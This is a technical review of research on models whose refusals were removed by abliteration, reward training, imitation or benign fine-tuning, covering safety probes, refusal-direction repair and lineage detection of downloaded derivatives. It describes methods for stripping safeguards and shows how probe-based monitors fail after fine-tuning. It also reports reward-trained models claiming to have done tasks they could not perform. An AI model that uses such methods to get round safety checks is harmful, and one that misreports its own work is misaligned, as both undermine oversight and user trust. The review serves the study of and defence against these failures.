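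The abliteration results also conflict with Reblitz-Richardson's, where abliteration reduced correct moral judgements more in Llama-3.1-8B than in Qwen2.5-7B. Here, it degraded the Qwen model's safety ratings more. The two studies used different edits and questions, so a difference between these derivatives may not be a fixed property of the model family. Reward training doesn't always preserve such ratings either. A version of Gemma 3 12B trained by reward rated harmful requests about two points lower than the original did, on a scale from 0 to 9.

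If a model still judges a request to be harmful, prompting it to use that judgement might restore the refusal. Kabir and Tiganj tested this by telling models to consider, before answering, whether the request was unsafe, whether a safe assistant should refuse it and whether an answer would enable harm. The reward-trained Qwen model's harmfulness score fell from 5.00 to 1.00, the lowest possible, while the imitation-trained Qwen model's fell only from 4.8 to 4.1. The effect on the abliterated models again depended on the model family.

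Kabir and Tiganj infer that the reward-trained models' safety representations remain available but no longer reliably guide their behaviour. The drop to 1.00 is evidence that the model can still refuse, but weaker evidence for this explanation, because the instruction strongly hints at the desired answer. The reward-trained models still followed instructions about as well as the originals, while the imitation-trained ones had lost much of that ability, so the test partly measures instruction-following. Putting the same instruction before harmless requests would show whether the model was assessing each request or just responding to the hint.

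The imitation-trained Llama model doesn't fit the claim that imitation-trained models barely respond. Its harmfulness score fell from 4.9 to 2.5, more than half the range of the scale. The model may have retained some recognition of harm that the audit missed. Or the longer prompt may have made an already damaged model less coherent, since garbled answers also get low harmfulness scores. Counting refusals would distinguish these explanations better than the average score does.

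Other derivatives respond less readily to safety prompts. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026) examined models that comply with all requests, some of which developers make for research on dangerous capabilities. Most of them still helped with harmful requests when a system prompt told them to refuse, although they could obey other system prompts. The researchers also trained their own models to comply, first by imitation and then by reward, and found it hard to make these refuse through prompting. Adding training on a written description of the intended character made the models more likely to obey a prompt to refuse. Reward training therefore doesn't guarantee that a safety instruction will work, and the rest of the training seems to affect whether it does.

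Two of the existing models in that study often expressed regret after giving a harmful answer if the user questioned them about it. Like the audit, this shows that a model can condemn an answer it has just given, but not that it knows how its training changed it. When Kabir and Tiganj asked their reward-trained Llama model whether it was more likely than a typical aligned assistant to comply with harmful requests, it said yes. But the unaltered Llama model also said yes, and the reward-trained Qwen model said no.

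### Restoring the refusal direction

In the repair experiment, Kabir and Tiganj reset the component of the model's activations along the refusal direction *r̂*, without relying on the model's stated judgements. They took the target value for each harmful request from the aligned model and varied the strength of the correction, λ.

When λ is 1, the derivative gets exactly the aligned model's component, and larger values overshoot it. The experiment covered a range of layers and strengths, with random directions as a control, and the result reported for each derivative is its best. In both families, the order matched the one reported earlier, with the abliterated models recovering most and the imitation-trained ones hardly at all.

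The repair doesn't make the same change to each model, so these results don't rank the methods by how much damage they did. Suppose the aligned model's component for some request is 10, the abliterated model's is 0 and the reward-trained model's is still 7. With λ at 1, the repair adds 10 to the abliterated model and only 3 to the reward-trained one.

In the abliterated model, the repair puts back what the edit deleted, so its success is close to what the algebra predicts and doesn't show that the rest of the model is undamaged.

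The partial repair of the reward-trained models is more informative. These models had kept much of the separation along *r̂* and still complied. If bringing the component fully back to the aligned model's value doesn't restore all the refusals, something else must also be contributing to the compliance. The later layers may respond less to the direction, or other changes in the activations may outweigh it. In the toy model, this would be like raising the threshold that *b* has to pass without changing *a* or *k*.

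The imitation-trained models could fail for a similar but more extreme reason. They may no longer be able to write a coherent refusal even when the signal for one is present. It is also possible that other directions now control refusal.

### Side effects beyond safety

The derivatives also differ on tasks where refusal shouldn't matter. The table gives some results from Kabir and Tiganj's revised paper, in percent, with Qwen first and Llama second. Higher scores are better except in the last row.

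| Test | Aligned | Abliterated | Reward-trained | Imitation-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 83.8 / 76.9 | 84.7 / 77.0 | 83.7 / 77.5 | 74.6 / 2.4 |
| Following instructions | 68.9 / 60.3 | 69.5 / 60.9 | 66.8 / 60.9 | 24.9 / 23.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 62.9 / 55.0 | 60.2 / 50.8 | 60.0 / 45.0 | 45.9 / 41.4 |
| Questions testing social bias | 77.2 / 64.1 | 79.8 / 62.1 | 75.9 / 49.1 | 44.7 / 38.0 |
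| Accepting nonexistent things as real | 60.8 / 16.0 | 75.5 / 12.5 | 98.8 / 97.0 | 96.8 / 98.3 |

TruthfulQA scores fell in all six derivatives, which supports the earlier suggestion that part of the fall comes with losing refusals, whatever the method. Imitation training did the most harm overall. Reward training was nearly harmless to Qwen on the first four tests, but it lowered Llama's scores by 10 points on TruthfulQA and 15 on the bias questions, so it wasn't always less harmful than abliteration.

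In the last test, the models answered questions about things that don't exist. The reward-trained models accepted nearly all of these things as real, and they also claimed to have carried out tasks they had no means of performing. The reward-trained Llama model was closer to the original by CKA and RSA than either of the other Llama derivatives, yet it accepted 97% of the invented things as real, up from 16% before the training. Similar activations on harmful prompts evidently don't guarantee similar behaviour on other prompts.

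Further training that rewarded the models for admitting limits cut the acceptance rate to 78.8% in Qwen and 2.0% in Llama. Compliance with harmful requests hardly changed in Qwen (74.4% to 73.6%) and fell only slightly in Llama (80.7% to 75.6%). Claiming to be able to do anything is therefore separable from complying with harmful requests, even though the earlier training produced both.

This side effect may not require harmful data. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, trained four aligned models on mathematics and programming, by imitation and by reward. They tracked 15 aspects of alignment, including refusal, truthfulness and bias. Reward training clearly changed only three of the 60 combined scores, all in Llama-3.1-8B. One of these changes was a large rise in hallucination on the benchmark from which Kabir and Tiganj took their questions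 about nonexistent things. Perhaps rewarding a model for producing answers can teach it to answer when it shouldn't, whatever the subject.

*Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) is the nearest independent check on the other two methods. It compares abliteration with imitation training on six models. General ability fell by an average of 2.2% after abliteration and 13.4% after imitation training. In summaries of long dialogues, the rate of factual errors fell by 1.7 percentage points after abliteration and rose by 41.2 percentage points after imitation training. Most of the training examples were harmless, so much of the damage from imitation training may have little to do with learning to comply.

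However, Halloran's derivatives differ in how often they refuse. Abliteration removed more refusals than training in three of the six models, and fewer in the other three. One reasoning model refused 70.6% of harmful requests after abliteration, down from 81.2%, and lost more general ability than its trained counterpart. The pattern in Kabir and Tiganj's study is therefore common but not universal.

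### Method or amount of training?

The imitation-trained Llama model fell from 76.9% to 2.4% on school mathematics and from 68.3% to zero on a programming test, so it lost far more than its refusals. Heavy overtraining could explain its drift, the collapse in its safety ratings and the failed repair without any effect specific to safety.

The Qwen results are harder to dismiss because the imitation-trained Qwen model kept most of its mathematics and programming ability, yet its safety ratings also collapsed and restoring the refusal direction did almost nothing. The model was still damaged, as its score for following instructions fell from 68.9% to 24.9%. How damaged it looks also depends on the version of the paper. The first version of *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance* reports 9.1% on school mathematics and 34.8% on programming, while the revised version reports 74.6% and 71.3%. The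 scores for following instructions and on two reasoning tests are identical in both versions, so the model is probably the same and the authors probably ran or scored the other tests differently.

Kabir and Tiganj acknowledge that the imitation and reward training weren't matched. The number of updates differed, and imitation training used a much higher learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. When they stopped imitation training early, the model complied noticeably less than the reward-trained one, and further training damaged it more. They also report no repeat runs with different random seeds, so the results don't show how much two models made by the same method would differ by chance. They say the greater drift may partly reflect how the optimisation went. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* gives a similar warning about its own comparison of imitation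 and reward training, because the datasets and settings differed.

There is still a reason to expect reward training to stop closer to the original. The training favours answers that score above the average for their request by giving each one an advantage

*A* = (*r* − *r̄*) / *s*

where *r* is the answer's score, *r̄* is the average for all the answers to that request and *s* is their standard deviation. Once all the answers to a request score equally well, *r* − *r̄* is zero for each of them and the request stops changing the model. Imitation has no such stopping point. Its loss keeps falling as the model gives more probability to the exact wording of the sample answers, long after it has started to comply. A model that learns from its own answers also has less new wording to learn.

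Elcock and colleagues found the same ordering without harmful data. Imitation training changed the alignment scores by 4.96 percentage points on average, and reward training changed them by 1.53. Imitation training also reduced the distance between the average activations on harmful and harmless requests, while reward training largely preserved it.

They then trained models by imitation with an added penalty for departing from the original model's output probabilities. In the two models where they tested this, the strongest penalty cut the average change on a more detailed set of scores from 4.68 points to 2.29. In one of them, the distance between the averages was 0.87 of its original length under a weak penalty and 0.92 under stronger ones. So the amount of drift depends on how strongly training penalizes departures from the original model, as well as on the choice of imitation. Kabir and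 Tiganj's reward training had no such penalty, so something else kept their reward-trained models close to the original, possibly the lower learning rate.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, propose a more exact account of the difference. They approximate the probability that a model shows some behaviour as

*p* ≈ σ(β·(*z* + τ)), with *z* = *U*ᵀφ

Here φ describes the model's internal state, *U* picks out a few directions that matter for the behaviour, and *z* is the state's position along them. The logistic function σ turns this position into a probability, using the readout β and the offset τ. Training can change the behaviour by moving the directions in *U*, which Wang and colleagues call rewriting. It can also do so by moving the states along the same directions or by changing the readout or the offset, and they call all of these reweighting.

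To detect rewriting, they compared *U* before and after training by the average squared cosine of the angles between the two sets of directions. The score is 1 if the two sets span the same space. If *U* holds a single direction and training rotates it by 30°, the score is cos² 30°, or 0.75. They found that imitation substantially moved the directions, while reward training largely kept them but changed how the model used them.

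This matches Kabir and Tiganj's findings well. Their reward-trained models kept much of the separation along the old refusal direction but responded differently to it, while their imitation-trained models lost more of that separation. But Wang and colleagues studied repetitive text and sycophancy (agreeing with users regardless of the facts), not refusal, so their result makes the explanation more plausible without testing it.

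An older experiment suggests that dividing derivatives by training method is too coarse. In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) used imitation training to remove refusals from two copies of Llama-2-7B. One learned from harmful requests paired with compliant answers, while the other learned to adopt a new identity and open its answers by introducing itself. Both copies' harmfulness scores rose from nearly 1 to about 4.5 on a five-point scale.

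The two models were quite different internally. A harm direction taken from the aligned model no longer worked well in the upper layers of the model trained on harmful answers, but it worked about as well as before in every layer of the identity-trained model. Training on harmful answers had also shifted the model's activations much more on harmful requests than on harmless ones, while identity training had shifted them about equally on both.

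The two kinds of training also changed the first words of the answers through different mechanisms. Leong and colleagues measured the scores each model gave possible opening words before converting them into probabilities. Training on harmful answers lowered the scores of typical refusal openings such as "Sorry" by 7.0 on average, compared with 3.9 for identity training. Both kinds of training raised the scores of openings such as "Here". In the model trained on harmful answers, feed-forward blocks in the middle and upper layers lowered the scores of refusal words, roughly where the harm signal faded. In the identity-trained model, the feed-forward blocks before the last layer had little effect on those scores.

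Although the identity-trained model was trained by imitation, it resembles Kabir and Tiganj's reward-trained models. Its harm signal is intact but no longer leads to refusal. Leong and colleagues tested only one aligned model, but that is enough to show that imitation training doesn't always erase the signal.

The resemblance doesn't extend to how easily refusals come back. When Leong and colleagues started the answers with as many as 50 tokens of a refusal, both models still produced unsafe text, at about half the rate they did without it. The identity-trained model generally did worse. Adding Llama 2's standard safety prompt helped only slightly.

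## Does a fine-tuned model still recognise harmful requests?

A frozen probe can test whether a model recognises harmful requests without asking it for a rating, which a damaged model may be unable to give. Cao and colleagues applied such probes to all 138 of their models fine-tuned on ordinary data. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of these models, and the other 54, which largely kept their refusals, are a useful comparison group.

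The researchers fitted a separate probe for each layer of each aligned model, at the request's last token and at the template's last token. They fitted the probes on 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests and tested them on another 288 of each. For each model, they report the median over the layers from halfway up to just below the top.

### One request in three models

The bank-robbery request from the first section illustrates what Cao and colleagues measured. Llama-3.1-8B answered it after training on Alpaca (the general instructions) but not after training on GSM8K (the school mathematics problems). To compare probe scores between models, they used a scale where 0 is the aligned model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones.

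At the request's last token, the probe still classifies the request as harmful after fine-tuning on either GSM8K or Alpaca. At the template's last token, the request scored 1.02 in the aligned model and 1.01 after GSM8K. After Alpaca it scored 0.52, about halfway to the score of a typical harmless request. In terms of the toy model, training on Alpaca left *a* unchanged and roughly halved *b*.

At the template's last token, the scores for other requests to the same Alpaca-trained model changed by very different amounts. The score for a request for tools that collect email addresses fell from 0.65 to 0.01, and the model complied. The score for a request about stealing personal information rose from 0.97 to 0.99, and the model still refused. The score for a request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home fell from 0.97 to 0.30, but the model still advised against it. At the request's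 last token, all three scores were slightly higher than before fine-tuning.

The toy model is too simple here, because a smaller value of *k* would have shrunk all these scores in the same proportion. Training on Alpaca instead removed the signal at the template for only some requests.

### The pattern across the models

At the request's last token, AUROC was at least 0.9987 in every fine-tuned model, and the aligned model's threshold still classified at least 97.7% of requests correctly. Retention is a more sensitive measure when the classes start so far apart, and it ranged from 0.97 to 1.13. The most compliant model, a version of Ministral-8B, answered 91.7% of the harmful requests and had a retention of 1.03.

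Retention at the template's last token separated models whose refusals weakened from models that kept them. The table gives the median for each group, in that order. The first three rows use different probes on the main set of requests, the next two use the frozen linear probe on other requests, and the last is the request-length control.

| Readout | Request's last token (weakened / kept) | Template's last token (weakened / kept) |
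|---|---|---|
| Frozen linear probe | 1.03 / 1.01 | 0.38 / 0.87 |
| Refitted linear probe | 1.03 / 1.02 | 0.67 / 0.95 |
| Frozen probe with one hidden layer | 1.02 / 1.01 | 0.51 / 0.90 |
| Matched safe and unsafe prompts | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.80 / 0.96 |
| Requests from other sources | 0.84 / 0.94 | 0.46 / 0.89 |
| Control: request length | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.72 |

Across all 138 models, the more compliance had risen, the less separation remained at the template. The rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) was −0.87, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. Within single models, it ranged from −0.69 to −0.93. At the request's last token, the correlation was only 0.16.

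The kind of training data doesn't fully explain this. Fine-tuning on GSM8K didn't weaken refusals in most models, but it raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B, where it also produced the lowest template retention of any LoRA fine-tune (0.20 to 0.23). In four cases, repeat runs with the same model and data but different random seeds fell on both sides of the ten-point line. Each time, the runs that weakened refusals had lower template retention than the runs that didn't. Repeat runs differed in compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26, which is a reason for caution about studies that train each model once.

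Retention can't be converted into a compliance rate, however. Qwen3-32B kept 0.57 to 0.76 of its separation in runs that raised compliance by 11 to 20 points. Five runs of Gemma-3-12B kept only 0.42 to 0.50, although compliance rose by no more than 8 points. Retention is useful for ranking versions of one model but not very useful for comparing different models.

Cao and colleagues repeated the measurement with the difference-of-means directions from earlier work. The refusal direction, computed in the aligned model and held fixed, kept a median of 0.43 of its separation where refusals weakened and 0.88 where they held. The harmfulness direction kept 1.01 in both groups. At the template, harmful requests moved towards the harmless side, while harmless requests stayed about where they were. No harmless request crossed the old threshold in any model.

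The drift was largest for the requests that a model answered. On the scale from 0 to 1, the harmful requests that fine-tuned models answered had a median score of 0.39 at the template, compared with 0.62 for those they still refused. At the request's last token, the answered requests still scored 0.95. The aligned model's scores predicted poorly which requests the fine-tuned model would answer (AUROC 0.45 to 0.68 across models, against 0.70 to 0.96 for the fine-tuned model's scores), which suggests that the answered requests were not simply those the aligned model had already found borderline.

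### Does the drop at the template cause compliance?

Some of this correlation is inevitable, because the model chooses its first word at the template's last token. A model about to start a numbered list must differ there from one about to apologise, at least in its final layers. But the probe detects more than the next word, since the two groups of fine-tunes began to diverge well before the end, between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers. In five of the eight models, they differed visibly by the halfway point.

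The timing partly fits the idea that the drop in retention weakens refusals. Cao and colleagues also tested one LoRA run for each model and dataset partway through training. In the runs that ended with weakened refusals, median retention at the template had fallen to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 training steps, and it finished at 0.45. Compliance had risen by 9 points by step 25 and by 22 at the end. The activations therefore changed before most of the behaviour did, as one would expect of a cause. But the increase in compliance then more than doubled while retention hardly moved. Either the last small drop in retention has a very large effect, or something else changed as well.

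It is also unclear where the signal weakens between the two positions. Where refusals weakened, probes at the template's last token retained 0.48 on the attention outputs and 0.37 on the feed-forward outputs. The larger loss in the feed-forward blocks agrees with other evidence that they write the refusal. But each block's input includes the outputs of earlier blocks of both kinds, so a loss in one kind soon appears in the other.

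The first token doesn't determine the rest of the answer in every model either. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, trained a code-writing version of Qwen2.5-7B on harmful programming examples and gave it 110 harmful requests. For 32 of these, the model assigned a probability of at least 0.9 to opening with a refusal, but in 22 of those 32 cases it began to refuse and then produced harmful content. A probe just before the answer can't detect this failure. The models in the 138-model study learned from harmless data and may rarely behave this way, but the result is a reason not to assume that refusal is decided at the template's last token.

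Cao and colleagues leave open whether the drop at the template causes the weaker refusals or only accompanies them, and whether the information that survives at the request could be used to restore refusals.

### What else the probes might detect

The harmful requests came from two safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from two collections of everyday instructions. The probes did worse on requests from other sources, which shows that they partly detect this difference in source. Length doesn't explain their results, which barely changed on 202 pairs of harmful and harmless requests with equal word counts. Other differences in style are harder to rule out.

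Fine-tuning also does more damage on those other sources. At the request's last token, median retention was 0.84 in models whose refusals weakened and 0.94 in those whose refusals held. The loss is small, since AUROC fell by no more than 0.07. If part of the near-perfect retention on the original requests comes from differences between the sources, 0.84 may be the better estimate of how much of the harmfulness signal itself survives.

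The old threshold worked poorly on requests from new sources even before any fine-tuning. In the aligned models, the probe at the request's last token flagged only 27% to 51% of the unseen harmful requests and 1% to 6% of a set of harmless requests written to look harmful. The probe at the template's last token flagged 97% to 99% of the harmful requests and 47% to 83% of the harmless lookalikes. Aligned models often refuse such lookalikes, so the template probe seems to measure the inclination to refuse, as expected from Zhao and colleagues' separation of the two positions. Cao and colleagues suggest that a monitor at the request's last token would keep working after benign fine-tuning. That holds for requests like those it was fitted on, but on requests from other sources it would have missed about half or more of the harmful ones even before fine-tuning.

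The two positions also differ less on XSTest, which matches safe prompts with unsafe ones. Where refusals weakened, median retention at the template was 0.80 on XSTest, compared with 0.38 on the main set. In all four Qwen models, retention there was at least 0.94 after LoRA training that weakened refusals, about the same as after training that didn't. So, at least in those models, the large drop seems to affect the distinction between blatantly harmful requests and everyday ones, and it hardly appears when the harmless prompts resemble the harmful ones.

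The control probe for request length had a median retention of 0.99 at the request's last token, nearly the same as the harmfulness probe. Training on ordinary answers evidently changes little that a linear probe can detect at that position, whatever the probe measures. The harmfulness signal does survive there, but nothing suggests that it survives better than other information about the request.

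Cao and colleagues also tested a reasoning model, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Retention at the request's last token was 1.01 to 1.04 in all 15 fine-tunes. At the template's last token, it was 0.60 to 0.70 after fine-tuning on the three instruction datasets and higher after fine-tuning on the other two. They couldn't relate retention to refusals because fine-tuning on the instruction datasets had almost stopped the model from reasoning before it answered, so the judges were comparing two different kinds of text.

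### After training on harmful answers

Benign fine-tuning does not directly train a model to change how it responds to harmful requests. Someone who removes refusals on purpose trains the model on exactly those requests, which might well change how it represents them.

Zhao and colleagues tested this with models they had fine-tuned to accept harmful instructions. They report that the training had "minimal impact" on what they call the model's internal belief of harmfulness, measured at the end of the instruction, where the signal also survived benign fine-tuning. "Belief" is a stronger word than the measurement supports, because they measured where the activations lie. Cao and colleagues also describe the harmful training in Zhao and colleagues' study as narrow.

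The evidence at the template's last token is more mixed. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, trained six aligned models on harmful requests paired with compliant answers until the models almost never refused. They ran the training three times for each model and applied frozen probes at four layers, giving 72 measurements. AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995, so harmful prompts still tended to score higher than harmless ones. But accuracy at the old threshold was 0.60 or less in 49 of the 72 cases, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

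Lee and colleagues found that the threshold failed most where the scores had shifted furthest (a rank correlation of −0.80). In a second test, with twice as many harmful prompts as harmless ones, accuracy in some layers was only 0.33 or 0.34, about what a detector would score by calling every prompt harmless. When the researchers reset the threshold using harmless prompts alone, accuracy improved in most cases and fell in a few, ranging from 0.45 to 0.97.

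Even the AUROC figures are inflated, because Lee and colleagues tested the probes on the same prompts they had used to fit them in the aligned model. For Llama-3.1-8B they also ran a stricter test with new prompts, where AUROC was between 0.824 and 0.942. A classifier that used only the words in each prompt, and no activations, reached 0.813, so at the low end of that range the fine-tuned model's activations ranked the prompts hardly better than the words alone did.

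In their most useful control, Lee and colleagues tested where the surviving signal comes from by fitting new probes on three base models and their aligned versions. The base models reached an AUROC of 0.907 to 0.944 and the aligned ones 0.946 to 0.976, so safety training had added only about 0.03 to 0.04. They conclude that the separability that survives harmful fine-tuning was already present in the pretrained representation. A model without refusals may still distinguish harmful requests simply because it could do so before it was trained to refuse. Applying the aligned model's frozen probe to the base model would be a stricter comparison, since it would show whether safety training had at least changed how the model represents this information.

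Tian and colleagues found a similar result in three models trained on harmful examples. The models complied with 97% to 98% of harmful requests on one benchmark, but new probes at the final prompt token reached an AUROC above 0.97 in the late layers.

They also identified the feed-forward neurons that best distinguished harmful requests in each of five aligned models, and found that harmful training had lowered the activity of 44% to 55% of these neurons. They interpret this as extensive suppression, but about half would have become less active if training had pushed each neuron up or down at random.

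Lee and colleagues replaced all of a fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with the aligned model's activations for the same text, throughout the request and the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, doing this at layer 12 restored almost no refusals, but doing it at layer 15 made the model refuse 77% to 91% of harmful requests. Activations from an unrelated harmless prompt had almost no effect. The fine-tuned model's later layers can therefore still produce refusals when they receive the aligned model's activations.

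Writing back only the refusal direction recovered little in the same model, which agrees with Kabir and Tiganj's failed repair of their imitation-trained models. That repair may have failed because the later layers need more of the aligned state than one direction contains, not because they have forgotten how to refuse. Frozen probes at layer 14 could still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, so a ranking that a probe can recover is evidently not enough to make the later layers refuse.

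Heavier training may do more damage. In Leong and colleagues' experiment, a harm direction from the aligned model stopped working well in the upper layers of the model trained on harmful answers, and Kabir and Tiganj's imitation-trained models no longer rated harmful requests as harmful. The signal at the request may survive light training and fade as training continues, which would reconcile the findings. Or it may fade only at later positions, as it does after benign fine-tuning. Probing both positions at several stages of harmful training would distinguish these possibilities. The 138-model study can't do so because it covers only supervised training on harmless data and includes no models trained by reward.

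### Rotation and drift

Harmful training can also rotate a model's harmfulness direction. Tian and colleagues computed this direction in five aligned models before and after such training, and found that it had rotated by an average of 54.4°, including 69° in Llama-3.1-8B and 72° in Llama-3.2-3B. When they trained the same models with a defence that preserved many more refusals, the average was 20.4°.

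This seems to contradict the finding that harmfulness directions survive, but whether it does depends partly on where Tian and colleagues measured the angle. They state neither the token nor the layer. Their probes used the final prompt token, which they define elsewhere as the position that produces the first token of the answer. If they also measured the angle there, their "harmfulness direction" is closer to what this report calls the refusal direction, and we would expect a large change given the results for benign fine-tunes.

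Even at the request's last token, a rotation of that size wouldn't necessarily mean that the old readout had failed. Let Δ be the difference between the average harmful and harmless activations in the aligned model, Δ′ the same difference after training, and θ the angle between them. The share of the original gap that remains along the old direction is

(‖Δ′‖ / ‖Δ‖) cos θ

If the difference vector keeps its length, a rotation of 54.4° leaves 58% of the gap along the original direction. If it grows to 1.72 times its old length, the whole gap remains, and training has only added a difference at right angles to it. The angle alone doesn't show which of these happened. A refitted probe could succeed in both cases, so the rotation is consistent with the AUROC above 0.97.

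According to a summary by Cao and colleagues, Du and colleagues (2025) found in *Anchoring Refusal Direction* that the refusal direction drifts over successive training passes through benign instruction data. So the direction can move without harmful examples, which fits the lower retention at the template's last token.

In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) tracked Llama-3.1-8B during brief training on a few harmful examples. They first found a refusal cone in the aligned model, with *k* orthonormal directions as the columns of a matrix *B*₀. As training went on, the share of the activations' length that lay within the span of these directions kept falling for harmful requests. This is a frozen measurement, and it agrees with the drop along the refusal direction after benign fine-tuning.

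They also searched for the cone afresh at each stage, which gave a new matrix *B*ₜ, and defined

drift = 1 − (1/*k*) ‖*B*₀ᵀ*B*ₜ‖∗

Here ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which are the cosines of the angles between the two spans. The drift is therefore 1 minus the average cosine. It is 0 if the spans coincide and 1 if they are perpendicular, and it would be 0.42 for a single direction that has rotated by 54.4°. In the experiment, the drift rose throughout training, along with harmful compliance. Asif and Amiri conclude that training displaces the refusal geometry rather than just leaving it underused.

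This second measurement is harder to interpret because finding a refusal cone is a different task once the model has stopped refusing. Wollschläger and colleagues' search, for example, penalises a direction if the model still refuses harmful requests after that direction is removed. Almost any direction passes that test in a model that hardly refuses anything, so such a search could find a different cone even if the later layers responded to the old one exactly as before. Running the search several times on the unchanged aligned model would show how much cones can differ by chance. Adding the original directions to the fine-tuned model would show whether they still cause refusals.

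## What has been done to the models people download, and can it be detected?

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers knew each derivative's history because they had made it themselves. Someone who downloads a derivative has only the maker's description, which may be wrong or leave out most of that history. Hugging Face has a field for naming the parent model, but Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) point out in *modelDNA* that it is optional and unverified. They cite a measurement that more than 60% of the models on the site document no parent.

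Models labelled "abliterated" may have been modified by different procedures. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) examined two derivatives that their makers called abliterated. In the one made from Llama, the direction separating harmful from harmless requests had an average cosine similarity of only 0.45 with the original model's, and the separation had fallen from 5.67 pooled standard deviations to 3.33. In the one made from Gemma 2, the average similarity was 0.84 and the separation had hardly changed (4.66 to 4.54). The Gemma 2 results differ because the maker used another procedure. According to the maker's notes, the usual weight edit hadn't worked as expected because Gemma 2, like OLMo-3, normalises each block's output.

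### Twenty-three derivatives of one model

In *Gemma 4 E4B*, DreamFast compared 23 derivatives of a Google reasoning model with the original, tensor by tensor. A tensor is one stored array of weights, usually a matrix, and the original has 719. DreamFast is a single practitioner who picked popular or recent derivatives, and parts of the write-up conflict with each other. But few other comparisons cover so many derivatives of the same model under the same conditions.

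The edits changed between 21 and 381 tensors, or 3% to 53% of the total. KL divergence from the original, measured on the first token of answers to 100 harmless prompts, ranged from 0.0012 to 1.10.

| What changed | Derivatives | Tensors changed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output matrices | 3 | 21–29 |
| Attention and feed-forward output matrices | 10 | 34–84 |
| The same, plus matrices that decide where attention looks | 1 | 89 |
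| Feed-forward matrices and related gates, no attention | 1 | 152 |
| Seven kinds of tensor in all 42 layers | 4 | 294 |
| Twelve kinds of tensor | 4 | 345–381 |

None of these matches abliteration as Arditi and colleagues defined it. Their formula would change the token embedding and two output matrices in each of the 42 layers, at least 85 tensors in total. Two derivatives come close with 84, but most of the targeted edits cover only some layers. Two of them also change matrices that read from the residual stream, which the formula doesn't change. The algebraic guarantee from the section on abliteration therefore doesn't apply, because any output matrix the maker didn't edit can still write along the refusal direction.

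The number of changed tensors is a poor guide to what happened to refusal. Two derivatives differed from the original in the same 381 tensors, but the average change was 7.5 times as large in one of them. The one with the smaller changes refused just as many harmful requests as the original, although its maker describes its lineage as uncensored. The one with the larger changes scored 21 percentage points lower than the original on school mathematics. The count also includes tensors with only tiny numerical differences. In three of the four most widely edited derivatives, the typical tensor had barely changed, while a few had changed a great deal.

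KL divergence doesn't track refusal either. Several derivatives with a divergence below 0.01 had lost most of their refusals. Another, whose maker had targeted the model's habit of hedging, had a divergence of 0.296 and kept nearly all of its refusals. The divergence was measured on harmless prompts, so it picks up side effects and could easily miss the loss of refusals.

A published KL figure means very little without the procedure used to compute it, though makers often cite their own as evidence of a clean edit. DreamFast remeasured ten of them. Nine of the published figures were between 2.8 and 33 times higher than DreamFast's, and one was 89 times lower. Different prompts and different ways of computing the divergence probably explain most of this. DreamFast at first got about 1.2 for a derivative whose true figure was near 0.002, because the comparison used outdated output from the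 original model.

The four derivatives with 294 changed tensors show that the location of a change is weak evidence of its purpose. Seven kinds of tensor in 42 layers make 294, so any fine-tuning that updates all the main matrices would change the same tensors. Two of the four were distilled, meaning that their makers trained them to imitate text from another model, in this case examples of its reasoning. They still refused most harmful requests. The other two combine an earlier abliteration with further training and had lost most of their refusals. DreamFast classifies the derivatives inconsistently. In the introduction, DreamFast counts 16 abliterations, three mixtures and four derivatives that are neither, but in the section on weights, DreamFast says that none of the eight derivatives in the table's last two rows are abliterations, which leaves 15.

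Some supposedly separate releases were the same model. One pair had bit-identical weights, and a second pair had a cosine similarity of 0.99999, though neither release mentions the other. DreamFast reports four clusters of "identical weights", but within each of the other two, the releases share only the list of tensors that changed. The 23 releases therefore contain at most 21 distinct models. Studies that treat downloaded derivatives as independent samples need to check for duplicates, and the thousands of original models that 10a Labs counted may also include some.

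The identical pair also gives a rough idea of the measurement error. DreamFast generated the answers to harmful requests without random sampling, yet the judge's totals for the two copies differed by 3 out of 400. Their school mathematics scores differed by about half a point. Because the weights are the same, these differences must come from the software that ran the models, the judge, or some other file in the release, although DreamFast describes the gap in the judge's totals as a difference in safety. Fafuła found that an outdated chat template or mismatched quantisation alone can produce a spurious effect. Seven of the 23 releases also lacked 54 of the original's tensors, which DreamFast had to copy back in.

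### What lineage tests detect

If a model's description can't be trusted, its weights and activations may still show where it came from. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (October 2026) sets out two requirements for a test of a model's origin. Robustness means that a derivative stays recognisable after modification, and uniqueness means that an unrelated model scores low even if it has the same architecture. Removing refusals is a common modification, so a robust test has to recognise derivatives that have undergone it.

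*REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used CKA to compare the activations of Llama-2-7B with those of other models on 200 question-and-answer texts about common misconceptions. Models derived from Llama 2 scored 0.9585 on average, compared with 0.2361 for unrelated models. Llemma, a mathematics model derived from Llama 2 by training on a further 700 billion tokens, still scored 0.9962 at the layer REEF used for most tests. Comparing the weights directly worked much less well, giving a cosine similarity of only 0.01 between Llemma and Llama 2.

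The CKA scores don't transfer well to other families. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied the same test to Mistral-7B in *Ghost in the Transformer*. Four derivatives scored between 0.85 and 0.89, but an unrelated model scored 0.83. They also got 0.51 when they compared Llemma's weights directly with Llama 2's, so the result of that comparison depends on the implementation.

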